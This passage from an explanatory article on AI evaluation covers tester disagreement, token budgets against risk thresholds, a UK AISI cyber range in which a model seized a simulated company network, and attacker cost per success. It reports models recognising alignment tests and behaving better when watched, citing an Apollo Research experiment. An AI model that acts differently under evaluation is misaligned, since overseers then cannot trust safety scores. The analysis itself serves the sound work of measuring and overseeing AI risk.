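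Format alone can't explain why the two testers disagree. Each compared Astra and Sol on its own test, and the difference each found needs its own explanation. The two tests also used different tasks and defined failure differently. Astra may really be better at respecting limits in coding work and worse when a security exercise has reached a dead end. To isolate the effect of format, someone would have to rerun both models on AISI's tasks, changing one feature at a time, starting with the automated reply.

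In both sets of results, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Capability tests have this problem to a lesser degree. AISI calls it the main limitation of its study, and OpenAI acknowledges it for its own tests. OpenAI cites an experiment by the evaluation company Apollo Research in which GPT-5.5 had reason to think that high scores would lead to restrictions. In 52% of samples, the model's reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in a version without that incentive. If newer models recognise tests more often, their safety scores can improve without any change in how they behave for users.

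### Token budgets and risk thresholds

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could cause serious harm if someone wanted it to. Developers and governments may compare the results with a threshold that triggers stronger safeguards. The token budget can determine whether a model reaches that threshold, since using ten times the tokens improved performance by up to 59% in the AISI cyber tests mentioned earlier.

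Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 50%, and ten times as many tokens raise every model's score by half. These are invented scores:

| | 10 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 35% | 52.5% |
| New model | 42% | 63% |

If the tester uses the small budget for both models, neither reaches the threshold, although both would with more tokens. If the tester switches to the large budget for the new model only, the published score rises from 35% to 63%, and the new model appears to have crossed the threshold suddenly, although the old model could already cross it with the large budget before the new one existed. Of the 28-point rise, 17.5 points come from the extra tokens and 10.5 from the difference between the models at the large budget.

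The effect could be sharp in AISI's newest exercise, in which models had to take control of part of a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The fastest run cost about $50, which would be about 22 million tokens at the same price per token.

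With a limit of 10 million tokens, then, the same model would probably have failed all 12 attempts. With 100 million, it would have succeeded in at least half. (A model that knows its budget is small may work more economically, so the contrast could be less extreme.)

The budget does not explain the whole advance. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. By including Sol, AISI showed that the new exercise was not simply easier than earlier ones. A fault in the simulated network gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so their success is weaker evidence of how they would perform against well-defended companies. The network also had no security staff to respond, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

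If the test is sound, a score above the threshold is enough to show that the model has crossed it, but a lower score doesn't show that the model is safe. A better harness or more tokens might raise the score above the threshold.

A threshold can instead describe an ability, so it does not depend on one benchmark's score. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity after an investigation of what the model could do against well-protected software. One sound demonstration can show that a model meets such a threshold, but if testers find none, that result still depends on how hard they tried.

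The cost of a success is another useful measure, because an attacker can try repeatedly:

expected cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs $168 and 5% of attempts succeed, one success costs $3,360 on average. Many criminal groups could afford that, even though the success rate is far below a 50% threshold.
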